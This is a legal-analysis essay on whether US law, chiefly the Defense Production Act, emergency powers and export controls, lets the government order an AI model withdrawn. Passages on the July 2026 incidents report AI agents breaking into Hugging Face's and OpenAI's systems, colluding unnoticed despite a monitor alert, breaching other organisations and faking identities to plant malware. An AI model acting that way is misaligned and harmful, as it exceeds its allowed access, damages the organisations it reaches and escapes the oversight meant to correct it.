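# Can the US government order an AI model withdrawn? The Defense Production Act, emergency economic powers and reliance on goodwill

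## Withdrawing an AI model, and why a president needs a statute to order it

Withdrawing an AI model means ending access to it for some or all of its users. Developers do this voluntarily when they retire an old version or find a fault in a new one. It is less settled whether the United States government can make them do it. Congress has passed no statute for this purpose, so officials have to look for authority in older laws. The main candidates are the Defense Production Act of 1950, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 and the export laws. The first lets the president direct private industry for the national defense. The second lets the president block transactions that involve a foreign element after declaring an emergency. The Commerce Department used the export laws in June 2026 against two models made by the American developer Anthropic.

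Before anyone used these statutes this way, the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* examined whether existing law could support a full licensing system for advanced chips and for the training and release of models. It concluded, in short, that it could not. Whether existing law could support an order to withdraw one model is less clear, because such an order is narrower than a licensing system.

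### Four test orders

A trained model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls or rents. Users send requests over the internet and receive answers, but never get a copy of the weights. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how American courts might treat limits on AI, therefore lists access to a hosted model and the release of weights as separate things for a regulator to control. Four hypothetical orders show the practical differences.

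A *general shutdown* would require the developer to end all access to a hosted model. The government might want one if criminals got around a model's safeguards and used it to break into hospital networks faster than the hospitals could repair them, and the developer had no fix. The developer would only need to stop its servers from answering requests, and it could restore access later because it would still have the weights. Cloud companies that offer the model to their own customers would have to stop too. Much of the disruption would fall on businesses that have built the model into their products, because those products might stop working.

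A *foreign-access ban* would require the developer to cut off users who are foreign nationals or who are abroad. The government might order one in an emergency, for example if it had intelligence that a hostile state's hackers were working through ordinary paid accounts. A developer can make a fair guess at a user's location from a network address or a payment card, though users can disguise both. Nationality is harder to determine, because a Brazilian engineer living in Ohio looks to the developer like any other customer there unless someone has checked a passport. A developer that has never collected such documents and must comply the same day may have to cut off every user to be sure of excluding foreign nationals.

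A *weights takedown* would require a developer to remove weights it has already published. The government might want one if, a week after publication, biologists discovered that a little further training removes the model's safeguards and leaves it able to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The developer could delete the files from its own site and ask other sites to do the same, which would stop new downloads wherever the files were removed. But anyone who had already downloaded the weights would still have them and could upload them again, in another country if necessary. A takedown order is therefore most useful in the first hours after publication, before many people have copies.

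An *internal stop* would require the developer to stop running a model inside its own company. An incident in July 2026 is an example of an emergency in which the government might want one. Hugging Face, a company whose website many developers use to share models and data, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) had broken into its infrastructure. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, then said that its models were responsible. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the agents took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for an evaluation.

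Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws a timeline from a technical report that OpenAI published in August. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The agents then ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Two models were involved, chiefly a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

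Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three organisations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, described an agent in a British government test that faked identities to plant malware.

If a federal official had wanted to stop OpenAI's research model on 27 June, only the company could have ended the run. The model had no customers to cut off and no public files to delete, and hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have known the run was happening. Even the company's staff did not notice for weeks that the models had begun colluding, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026). Stopping an internal model therefore depends on the government having information that it would not need to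 shut down a famous product.

### The steel seizure case

A president facing one of these emergencies could sign an executive order, but it would have legal effect only if it rested on Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's own powers, or on power that Congress has delegated, as the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* explains. The Supreme Court's decision in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) shows how much this requirement matters.

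In the winter of 1951–52, while American troops were fighting in Korea, the steel companies and their union failed to agree on a new contract. The union called a national strike for 9 April. A few hours before it was due to begin, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Truman argued that a stoppage would endanger the troops. The companies obeyed under protest and sued Sawyer.

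The steel companies won in the Supreme Court by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, held that the president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorised the seizure, and the government did not argue that one did. It had chosen not to use the seizure provisions of the Defense Production Act, which it called "much too cumbersome". In 1947 Congress had also considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes, and had voted the proposal down. Black held that the Constitution did not authorise the seizure either, because commanding the armed forces does not entitle a president to take private property at home to keep production going, and the duty to execute the laws does not include the power to make them.

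An order to stop running an AI model, with no statute behind it, would have the same defect Black found in Truman's order, because the president would be setting a policy and the rules for carrying it out, which is the legislature's job. The two orders differ in other ways. Truman wanted to keep the mills working, whereas a shutdown order would stop a service and leave the company in its owners' hands. A government lawyer could call that a milder intrusion, but Black's reasoning did not depend on how heavily the order burdened the owners.

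Lawyers now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence than on Black's opinion. Jackson sorted presidential acts into three groups by their relation to what Congress has done. When Congress has expressly or implicitly authorised the act, the president's power is at its greatest, and anyone who challenges the act carries a heavy burden. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is likely to depend more on events than on legal theory. When the president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, presidential power is "at its lowest ebb", and a court can uphold the act only by finding that Congress had no power to legislate on the subject.

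Under this scheme, a president's order for a general shutdown would belong in the strongest category, and would probably stand, if a statute covered it. Without one, the government would argue that the order falls in the twilight zone, because Congress has never addressed the withdrawal of AI models and so has not forbidden it. The developer would answer as Jackson did in 1952. He found that Congress had not left the seizure of property to the president's discretion, because it had passed several statutes on the subject, each with conditions, and Truman had used none of them. The developer would say that Congress has likewise passed statutes on directing industry for defence, on foreign threats and on exports, each with limits, and that a president who went around those limits would be defying Congress. Congress has also let the seizure provisions of the Defense Production Act lapse. The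 developer's argument seems the stronger one where a statute comes close to covering the case but its conditions are unmet. It is weaker where the danger is of a kind that no existing statute covers, as may be true of an AI agent loose on a network.

*Youngstown* leaves some room for a president to order a withdrawal without a statute. Justice Harold Burton, who voted with the majority, noted that the country did not face an imminent invasion or attack, and left open what a president might do if it did. Justice Tom Clark thought that where Congress has laid down no procedure, the president's power depends on the gravity of the situation. Three dissenters would have upheld the seizure. So five of the nine justices either accepted some emergency power without specific legislation or declined to exclude it. An AI agent in the middle of disabling the power grid might justify such an order. A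 model that could help someone disable it next month looks much more like the steel strike, a serious danger that leaves time to use the procedures Congress has provided.

### What declaring an emergency adds

Jackson was not persuaded that presidents need unwritten emergency powers, partly because Congress had already granted so many by statute. An official list from 1939 contained ninety-nine statutes with powers for war or emergency. By 1973 a Senate committee had counted about 470 such provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2019). Most of them can be used only after the president declares a national emergency.

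The National Emergencies Act of 1976, codified in the U.S. Code's *National Emergencies* chapter (2018), governs how a president activates emergency powers. The president declares the emergency, sends the proclamation to Congress immediately and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The president must also name the provisions of law under which the government will act, and nobody may use any emergency power until then. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can end it sooner only by a joint resolution that becomes law, which in practice requires the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

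A president can easily declare a national emergency. The National Emergencies Act does not define the term, and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, observes that the word "emergency" is itself the only statutory limit on what qualifies. The harder step is naming a statute that already grants the power needed, because the act creates no powers of its own. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush declared an emergency and listed particular sections of the laws on the armed forces and the Coast Guard, and the declaration gave him the powers in those sections. A president who declared an emergency over a runaway AI model would gain only the powers in existing emergency statutes that fit the situation, if any did.

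Of the three main candidates, only the International Emergency Economic Powers Act requires the president to declare a national emergency. The threat must be "unusual and extraordinary" and have its source wholly or substantially outside the United States. The Defense Production Act requires no declaration, and the Congressional Research Service gives it as an example of a law that is available at any time. Export control law also operates in ordinary times.

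### The major questions doctrine

Even a broadly worded statute may not be enough. Under the major questions doctrine, courts refuse to read a statute as granting a power of vast economic or political significance unless Congress has granted it clearly. The Congressional Research Service's *The Major Questions Doctrine* (2022) traces how the Supreme Court has used the doctrine. In 2021 the Court rejected a public health agency's nationwide ban on evictions during the COVID-19 pandemic, noting that the ban covered at least 80 per cent of the country and would cost tens of billions of dollars. In 2022 it rejected a workplace rule on vaccination and testing that affected more than 80 million people. The Court has never specified how large a question must be to count as major, or exactly how clearly Congress must write.

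The government would argue that withdrawing one model is not a major question, because the order binds a single company and a single product. The company would reply that the Court considers the breadth of the power an agency asserts, not just its first use, and that a statute read to allow switching off one model would allow switching off any of them. That reply has some force for a model on which a large part of the economy depends, but rather less for an unreleased one that only its developer's staff can use. Urgency may not help the government either. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a Supreme Court case about tariffs, three justices wrote that the major questions doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes, though three others in the majority saw no need to invoke the doctrine.

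Mark and Scher conclude that, under the doctrine and other rules of administrative law, Congress would have to pass new legislation before an agency could require developers to seek approval to release their models. The executive order on AI that President Trump signed in June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine new models. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* similarly argues that a compulsory scheme with no plausible statute behind it would have failed in court immediately. Both judgments concern standing systems that would bind a whole industry, so they apply only partly to a single order issued in an emergency under a statute that arguably fits.

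### How fast a court can act

A company that receives a doubtful order can refuse it and risk the penalties, or obey and sue, as the steel companies did. The usual basis for a suit is the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 statute that lets courts set aside agency action that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's legal authority. The act does not cover the president's own acts, as the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* in 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Can a President Amend Regulations by Executive Order?* This gap matters less in practice because presidents have traditionally told agencies to act and courts have then reviewed what the agency did, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *On Direct Exercises of Presidential Power* describes. If a president did act directly, the company could still ask a court to use its judge-made power to stop unlawful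 executive action, which is older than the act. Lawfare's *NRC v. Texas and Nonstatutory Review of Executive Action* calls this a useful means of challenging presidents in particular.

A full ruling can take many months, so temporary remedies matter most to a company whose product is offline. A judge can grant the faster one, a temporary restraining order, within days or even hours. Under the U.S. Code's *Rule 65*, the judge may do so without first notifying the government if an affidavit sets out specific facts that justify it. *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)* of the federal civil rules limits the order to 14 days, which the judge can extend once for good cause, or for longer if the government consents. A preliminary injunction can last until the case ends, but the judge may grant it only after notice to the government, and in practice after written arguments and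 a hearing, which usually takes weeks. For either remedy, the company must show that it will probably win and that it faces harm that money could not later repair. The judge also weighs the public interest, and may be reluctant to let a model back online after reading a classified account of the danger.

*Youngstown* shows how long an unlawful order can last, even in a case that moved exceptionally fast. Truman signed the seizure order on 8 April. The trial court granted a preliminary injunction on 30 April, but an appeals court suspended it the same day, and the seizure stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled on 2 June, 55 days after the order. That could be long enough for a general shutdown meant to give engineers a few weeks to repair a fault. But if a restraining order allows model weights back online for even a few days, it may permanently defeat an order to take them down.

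### What to ask of each statute

Whether the government can lawfully order a withdrawal therefore depends on the wording of particular statutes, and first on whether they cover AI services at all. Congress wrote most of these laws with physical goods, property or payments in mind, whereas users of a hosted model receive answers but no copy of the model. Published weights raise a different problem because, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, export rules generally exclude software that is already freely available to the public.

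The statute must also allow the government to stop an activity, not just require one. According to the same survey, federal agencies used the Defense Production Act during the COVID-19 pandemic to increase production of masks and ventilators. They did not use it to stop anyone from making anything.

The power may also require a foreign element. A ban on foreign access has one by definition, but there isn't obviously one when American criminals use an American model to attack American hospitals. An order to stop internal use of a model may involve no foreigner, customer or transaction.

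The last question is how soon an order binds a company. Under some powers, an order takes effect only after a declaration, a published rule or a hearing, while under others it takes effect as soon as the company receives a letter. The delay matters because OpenAI's agents did much of their damage over a weekend.

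## The Defense Production Act's power to demand information

In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make AI developers report on their largest models. The government has therefore treated the Act as covering AI, but that alone does not show that the Act could be used to remove a model.

The DPA originally had seven parts, called titles, of which three remain. Title I covers the priority of government contracts and the distribution of goods and services, and Title III covers loans and subsidies. Title VII contains definitions and other powers, including the power to demand information, which is in section 705.

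Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has done so at least 53 times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), though it let the Act lapse in October and November 2025. The Act was next due to expire on 30 September 2026. Congress presumably extended it, because President Trump invoked it again in October 2026 to increase oil production, according to Jeyaretnam's *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (2026).

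### What section 705 covers

Section 705, which the U.S. Code titles *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The president may require reports, make a company keep records, inspect its books and premises, and take sworn testimony. The information must be "necessary or appropriate", in the president's discretion, to enforce or administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

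Congress has widened the Act's definition of "national defense" since 1950, according to *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a policy brief that argues Biden misused the Act. The term originally covered military and atomic energy programmes. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and the protection of critical infrastructure after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Critical infrastructure includes computer systems whose loss would seriously weaken the country's security, economy or public health.

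Section 705 also requires officials, before collecting anything, to define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a district court to order it to comply, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Anyone who wilfully refuses to comply also faces up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. The fine is trivial for a large AI developer, but its executives would have reason to fear prison.

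Section 705 extends the power to demand information for two years after the Act ends. But section 705 is among the provisions that expire, so a developer that received a demand during a lapse could dispute whether it had to answer.

Presidents have delegated this power to the Commerce Department. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, uses the power mainly to survey industries that supply the armed forces. BIS sends a company a letter that explains the survey and sets a deadline. The company must answer completely, even if it has promised a customer to keep the information secret. BIS treats an answer as non-compliant if it gives only totals when BIS asked for details. Extensions generally last no more than two weeks.

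These surveys are routine. They cover topics such as employment, suppliers, finances and research, and BIS estimated in a Federal Register notice that 28,000 businesses a year would each spend 8 to 14 hours answering them. In November 2026 the government announced a survey of about 500 organisations in industrial 3D printing, according to Newsroom America. Each survey normally records the state of an industry at one moment. The Institute for Law & AI found that BIS had last assessed the American AI sector in 1994.

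### The 2023 reporting order

Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) called for much more information. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from two groups. The first was companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are large, general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses. The second group was anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster, a set of connected machines that can train a model together.

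Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do, so the order used computing power as a provisional test. It covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (elementary calculations). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic codes of viruses, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. A cluster counted if it was housed in a single data centre, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

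Developers had to supply three kinds of information:

- their current and planned training and development work, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and possessed the weights of their models, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, and any measures the company had taken in response.

Until the government issued guidance on red-teaming, developers had to report any tests they had run on whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain, could find and exploit software flaws, or might copy itself and spread. Owners of computing clusters had to report only the clusters' location and computing power. The order also directed Commerce to propose rules on how cloud providers identify foreign customers, but it based those rules on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

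On 26 January 2024, two days before Commerce's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. That September it proposed making the reports regular, in a draft rule published in the Federal Register (2024). A company would notify BIS every quarter if it was carrying out a training run above 10²⁶ operations or planned to start one within six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that stopped such work would still have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

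The draft kept the 10²⁶ threshold and left biological models to a separate survey. For clusters, it raised the networking speed threshold to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre. BIS thought between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. It estimated that the new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports.

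The rule never took effect. The AGORA database of AI policy documents still listed it as a proposal in November 2024, under the title *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). This removed the instruction to collect the reports but left section 705 unchanged, so a later president could issue a similar instruction.

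### Whether the order was lawful

The Institute for Law & AI knew of no lawsuit against the reporting duty when it examined the order, and companies had little reason to sue after the order was revoked. The arguments about the duty therefore come from politicians, lobbyists and legal commentators, and no court has ruled on them.

Some critics said that the Act concerns production, not restriction. The Institute for Law & AI considers this objection legally dubious, and the text of section 705 supports the Institute's view. The draft rule restricted very little, because a company that filed a report could go on training and selling its model without a waiting period or approval.

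Mehra makes a more careful version of the argument. Section 705 covers only information that helps to administer the Act, and the Act exists to ensure the country has the goods and services its defense requires. AI was not in short supply. In Mehra's view, the reports looked more like preparation for future regulation than help with producing anything. Mehra relies on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court reviewed an order President Clinton had issued under a broadly worded law on government purchasing. The court required a clear connection between the order and the law's purposes, and did not accept a beneficial result as enough.

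BIS had tried to show such a connection. It pointed out in its draft rule that manufacturers of aircraft, tanks, radar and cybersecurity software already use AI, so the government needed to know how many companies were building advanced models, whether the models were reliable and whether an enemy could disable them. This is a fairly ordinary reason for an industrial survey. BIS also wanted to know whether terrorists or hostile states could use the models to develop weapons, which is less closely connected to production. BIS argued that the answers would show whether the defense industry needed investment to counter the danger. A court might accept that, but this part of the order is the most vulnerable to Mehra's objection, and it would also matter most to an official thinking about withdrawing a model.

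Mehra also objects that the order was concerned with fraud, discrimination and lost jobs, which have little to do with defense. Those concerns appear elsewhere in the order, but Section 4.2 refers to national defense and critical infrastructure, and its questions are mostly about security and dangerous capabilities.

Other critics argued that AI did not present a national emergency. The institute finds this dubious too, and section 705 does not mention an emergency. The critics do have some support from President George H. W. Bush, who said when Congress renewed the Act in 1992 that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would intrude inappropriately on American business owners and workers. His remark has no legal force, and Congress undercut it in 2003 by expressly approving industry studies without limiting them to wartime.

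The institute takes the indefinite duration of the reports more seriously. Earlier surveys collected information at a single point in time, whereas Biden's order required it "on an ongoing basis", which the institute calls unusual. The wording of the statute still favours the government, because it lets the president require reports and record-keeping, with no limit on how often. But courts sometimes distrust a new use of an old power, and a permanent reporting system for one industry would have been new.

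Mehra suggests that a court might go further and apply the major questions doctrine, because the order could impose large costs and delay products. That is hard to believe given BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours across 15 companies, or about 330 hours each. The bureau's ordinary surveys take up 308,000 hours of American businesses' time every year. The estimate may well be too low, but the true burden would have to be vastly greater to compare with that of the eviction ban the Supreme Court rejected in 2021.

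Even Mehra accepts that a narrower order could be lawful. It would have to address specific threats and serve tangible defense needs, for example by making developers disclose security vulnerabilities that a foreign adversary could exploit. So the disagreement is mostly about which questions the government may ask AI developers under the Act. A court would probably have upheld at least some of the questions in Biden's order.

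### Why a duty to report is not a power to stop

Even if the whole order was lawful, that would not mean a president can use the Act to remove a model. Section 705 lets the government require reports, inspect property and question people, but only to obtain information. The phrase "necessary or appropriate" does not extend that power, because it describes which information the president may collect. The power to inspect property would let an official look round a data centre but not switch off the servers.

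Section 706 of the Act allows the government to ask a court for an injunction, but the court can act only against a violation of the Act. Suppose a developer reports, accurately and on time, that its testers got a hosted model to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The developer has done what section 705 requires, and leaving the model online doesn't violate that section. If the developer had hidden the result, a court could order it to hand over the test records and a jury could convict the people responsible, but the model would still stay online.

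None of the four test orders could therefore rest on section 705, but officials can use the section to find out that there is something to stop. This matters most for an internal stop. Under the draft rule, a developer would have had to disclose a sufficiently large training run up to six months before it began, and BIS could then have asked for test results long before any customer saw the model.

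The reports would have been much less useful once something had gone wrong. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert on 27 June 2026. Under the draft rule, the company's quarterly notifications would have been due on 15 April and 15 July, and it would have had another month to answer detailed questions. The rule also required notification only of training runs and new clusters, and the agents were taking part in an evaluation. An official who already suspected a problem could have sent a separate demand with a shorter deadline, since section 705 sets no minimum time for a reply. But if the company had refused, the government would have had to wait for a court order.

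The value of the information varies among the other test orders. Red-team results could show that a hosted model is dangerous enough to justify a general shutdown. They could also give early warning about a model whose weights a developer plans to publish, although a list of who possesses the weights would be of little use once anyone could download them. Section 4.2 did not require developers to report who their users were, so its reports would have given officials little help in designing a foreign-access ban.

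The information could also support an order under a different statute. To defend a withdrawal order in court, an agency needs evidence of the danger, and a developer would find it awkward to dispute its own testers' findings. BIS could use such evidence itself because it also administers export controls. Section 705 forbids officials to publish or disclose confidential answers unless the president, or now the head of BIS, decides that secrecy would harm the national defense. It does not expressly prevent BIS from consulting the answers in its other work. But if BIS demanded test results only to build a case under export law, the developer could argue that the demand had nothing to do with administering the DPA and that section 705 did not authorise it.

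## Whether the Defense Production Act's power over supply can stop a service

A president who wanted to withdraw a model under the DPA would have to rely on Title I, which lets the government tell companies what to supply and to whom. No administration has used it that way. The wording is broad enough that the attempt would not be absurd. But presidents have generally used Title I to get goods to whoever needs them most, while a withdrawal would keep a service from people who want it.

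### The powers in Title I

The main powers are in section 101, which the U.S. Code titles *Priority in contracts and orders*. The president can require a company to perform contracts that promote the national defense before its other contracts, and can make any company capable of the work accept such a contract. The president can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner, on whatever conditions and to whatever extent the president considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense".

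Six federal agencies hold these powers by delegation, according to the Institute for Law & AI. They follow the same regulations, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which BIS administers. An agency turns a contract into a *rated order* by rating it DO or DX. Companies must fill DO orders before unrated ones, and DX orders before both.

The government regularly uses rated orders in defense purchasing, including for software and computing services. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, considers this part of the power well established. A rated order for a hosted model's answers would put the government's requests ahead of those from other customers, who might wait longer but would still have access.

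Allocation goes further, because the government decides how a company or an industry divides up its whole supply. During the Korean War, officials used it to ration aluminium, copper and other materials between military and civilian production. Congress limited the power in 1952 and 1953 through section 101(b), which prevents the president from using section 101 to "control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" without making two findings. The president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that the country cannot otherwise meet its defense needs for the material without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause "appreciable hardship".

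Title I also forbids hoarding. Once the president designates a material as scarce, section 102 prohibits anyone from accumulating more of it than they reasonably need, or from accumulating it to resell above the market price. President Trump delegated this power to the health department in March 2020 to deal with hoarded medical supplies. The ban might apply to a developer stockpiling AI chips, but it is no use against a model, because the developer can copy the weights at almost no cost and so has no scarce stock.

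### Materials, services and national defense

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* are broad. "Materials" include commodities, components, products and "items of supply", as well as technical information and services ancillary to using them. "Services" include any effort needed for, or incidental to, the production, distribution or use of an industrial resource or a "critical technology item", as well as efforts needed for other national defense programmes. "Facilities" include nearly every kind of building except farms, churches and private homes, so a data centre qualifies.

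Besides critical infrastructure, the definition of national defense covers homeland security, which includes efforts to prevent terrorist attacks in the United States and to make the country less vulnerable to them. An official could easily argue that this definition covers the threat from a model that helps people attack hospital networks or make a virus.

### Rules on refusing orders and on allocation

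The regulations (15 CFR part 700) are more detailed than the statute and in some ways stricter. Under the rule reprinted in FEMA's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders*, a company must accept every rated order it receives and fill it regardless of its other commitments. It may not charge the government more than it charges for comparable unrated orders.

Rozenshtein explains that there are exceptions, and a company may refuse an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or payment, or if the order is for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. The Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019), a company can also refuse an order for something it makes only for its own use.

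The Commerce Department's allocation rules, *Allocation Actions* in the Code of Federal Regulations, provide for three kinds of order. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders it has not yet received. An allotment limits how much of something a company may use for a given purpose. A directive requires a company to do something or refrain from doing it. Under the regulation, a directive can, for example, require a company to "stop or reduce production of an item" or can "prohibit the use of selected materials, services, or facilities".

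A government lawyer defending a withdrawal would probably start with those examples, because they appear to authorise stopping a service outright. Commerce published this part of the rules in 2014, and Congress has renewed the Act several times since without overriding it.

But under the same rules, Commerce can issue a directive only if rated orders would not secure enough of a material, service or facility for the national defense, or if relying on them would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the economy. Commerce may not ration goods or services at the retail level. It must spread the burden fairly among suppliers and may not make any company give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. Before acting, it must write a plan describing the shortage, the share of output it will allocate to each purpose and the effect on civilians. Each order must have a start date and an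 end date, so a directive could suspend a model but not ban it permanently.

Commerce could change these rules quickly, as it showed in August 2026. Until it does, a developer could ask a court to hold the department to them.

### How presidents have used allocation

For decades after the Korean War, presidents hardly used allocation. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, who has documented this. The Institute for Law & AI found that nobody had used the power since the end of the Cold War, but that was already slightly out of date. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) points out that in 2020 the Department of Homeland Security used Title I to restrict exports of certain protective equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic.

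Other pandemic-era orders relied on section 101 to keep supplies moving. In April 2020 President Trump found that meat and poultry met the conditions in section 101(b), and told the Secretary of Agriculture to ensure that processing plants kept operating. In May 2022 President Biden made the same finding about the ingredients of infant formula. The manufacturer Abbott had recalled several lines of powder after four infants fell ill, which left shops short. Abbott withdrew the powder, which might have been dangerous, voluntarily, and Biden used the DPA afterwards to help replace the lost supply.

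In August 2026 BIS issued an allocation order for tungsten waste and black mass, the shredded remains of lithium-ion batteries. From 27 August, American sellers had to allocate all their monthly sales to "US persons", which the rule defined as people or entities located in the United States, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). The order lasts a year. Sellers can ask for exceptions, for instance for exceptional hardship, and BIS intends to answer within 14 days. Pillsbury calls it the Commerce Department's first allocation order to restrict exports.

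The order depended on a presidential finding under section 101(b). In *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 101 of the Defense Production Act*, Trump (2026) declared the recoverable minerals scarce, critical and essential, and repeated the rest of the statutory test almost word for word. A president can evidently make the finding in two sentences. BIS then published the rule on 6 August and put it into force three weeks later. It accepted comments for 90 days, both before and after the rule took effect.

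The allocation power is therefore back in use, so a developer could not dismiss an order by saying the power had been abandoned. It would have to argue that the order differed from the government's actions on masks and scrap, where officials wanted more of a product to stay with American users.

### The argument for withdrawal by allocation

The best argument for using Title I to withdraw a hosted model has four premises:

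1. Running a hosted model for customers is a service.
2. Power to allocate a service includes power to allocate none of it to civilians.
3. Taking a dangerous model away from the public promotes the national defense.
4. Section 101(b) is no obstacle, either because the president has made the required finding or because it does not apply to services.

In ordinary English, a company that answers requests over the internet is providing a service. The government could also point to President Biden's reporting order, which makes it harder to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. The statutory definition is less favourable, because it ties services to an industrial resource, a critical technology item or a national defense programme, and a chatbot that helps people write cover letters has no obvious connection to any of these. The definition begins with "includes", so it may not be exhaustive.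 The president could also designate AI a critical technology, since the Act allows the president to designate any technology as essential to the national defense. But this would create another problem, because the Act defines a critical technology item as a kind of *material*, and section 101(b) restricts control over materials.

The premise about allocating none to civilians is much more doubtful. The scrap order partly supports it. A seller of tungsten waste may now allocate none of its sales to buyers abroad, so an allocation can leave a whole class of customers with nothing. The statute also lets the president allocate "to such extent" as the president deems necessary. The developer would answer that allocating means distributing, and that the tungsten still goes to somebody. If the government switches a model off for everyone, it has not distributed anything.

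The government would cite the regulation that lets a directive stop production, but in context that power makes sense as a way of freeing resources. If a factory stops making saucepans, the aluminium can go into aircraft. The statement of purposes in *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. Congress, 1950) refers to diverting materials and facilities "from ordinary use to national defense purposes" when the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs in time. An order to stop making saucepans because they are dangerous would be a product-safety order, and Title I has no provisions about product safety.

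A more careful official could repair the argument by allocating all of the model's service to defense agencies and none to the public. That order would at least distribute the service to someone. The agencies would then need some use for it, which is a problem for the capacity example below.

The government's strongest argument is that removal promotes the national defense. Congress stated that officials should use the Act to reduce the country's vulnerability to terrorist attacks. According to the Institute for Law & AI, guidance from the interagency committee on the Act also treats cyberattacks and pandemics as grounds for using priorities and allocations. The developer would argue, as Mehra does about the reporting order, that the Act exists to secure supplies and that AI is not in short supply. A court might still accept the president's judgement about what promotes the national defense,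 since section 101(a) leaves that to the president, but reject allocation as the means.

### Whether the civilian-market limit applies

If section 101(b) applies to the model, the president has to find that the model is scarce and essential to the national defense. A finding of scarcity would be strange because a hosted model can serve millions of people at once, limited mainly by the supply of chips. A finding that the model is essential would also be strange, because it would contradict the reason for the order, which is that the country is safer without the model. A court might therefore be more willing to question that finding than one about a material such as tungsten.

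The government would therefore do better to argue that section 101(b) does not apply, and the text gives it a good basis for doing so. In 1991 Congress added "services" to the allocation power in section 101(a) but left section 101(b) referring only to "any material". Section 101(c), a separate power over energy supplies, has its own limit on controlling the market that expressly covers "materials, services, and facilities", so Congress evidently knew how to protect the market for services when it wanted to.

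The government could also argue that switching off one model does not control the "general distribution" of anything, because customers can go to a competitor. That argument is stronger for one chatbot among several than for a model with no close substitute.

The developer can reply that the definition of materials already includes products and the services ancillary to using them, so a hosted model may be a material whatever the government calls it. It can also point out that presidents have read the limit broadly. In March 2020, Trump found that health resources met the conditions of section 101(b) and authorised the health department to control the distribution of medical materials in the civilian market, "including applicable services". Both arguments are reasonable, though the drafting history probably favours the government slightly.

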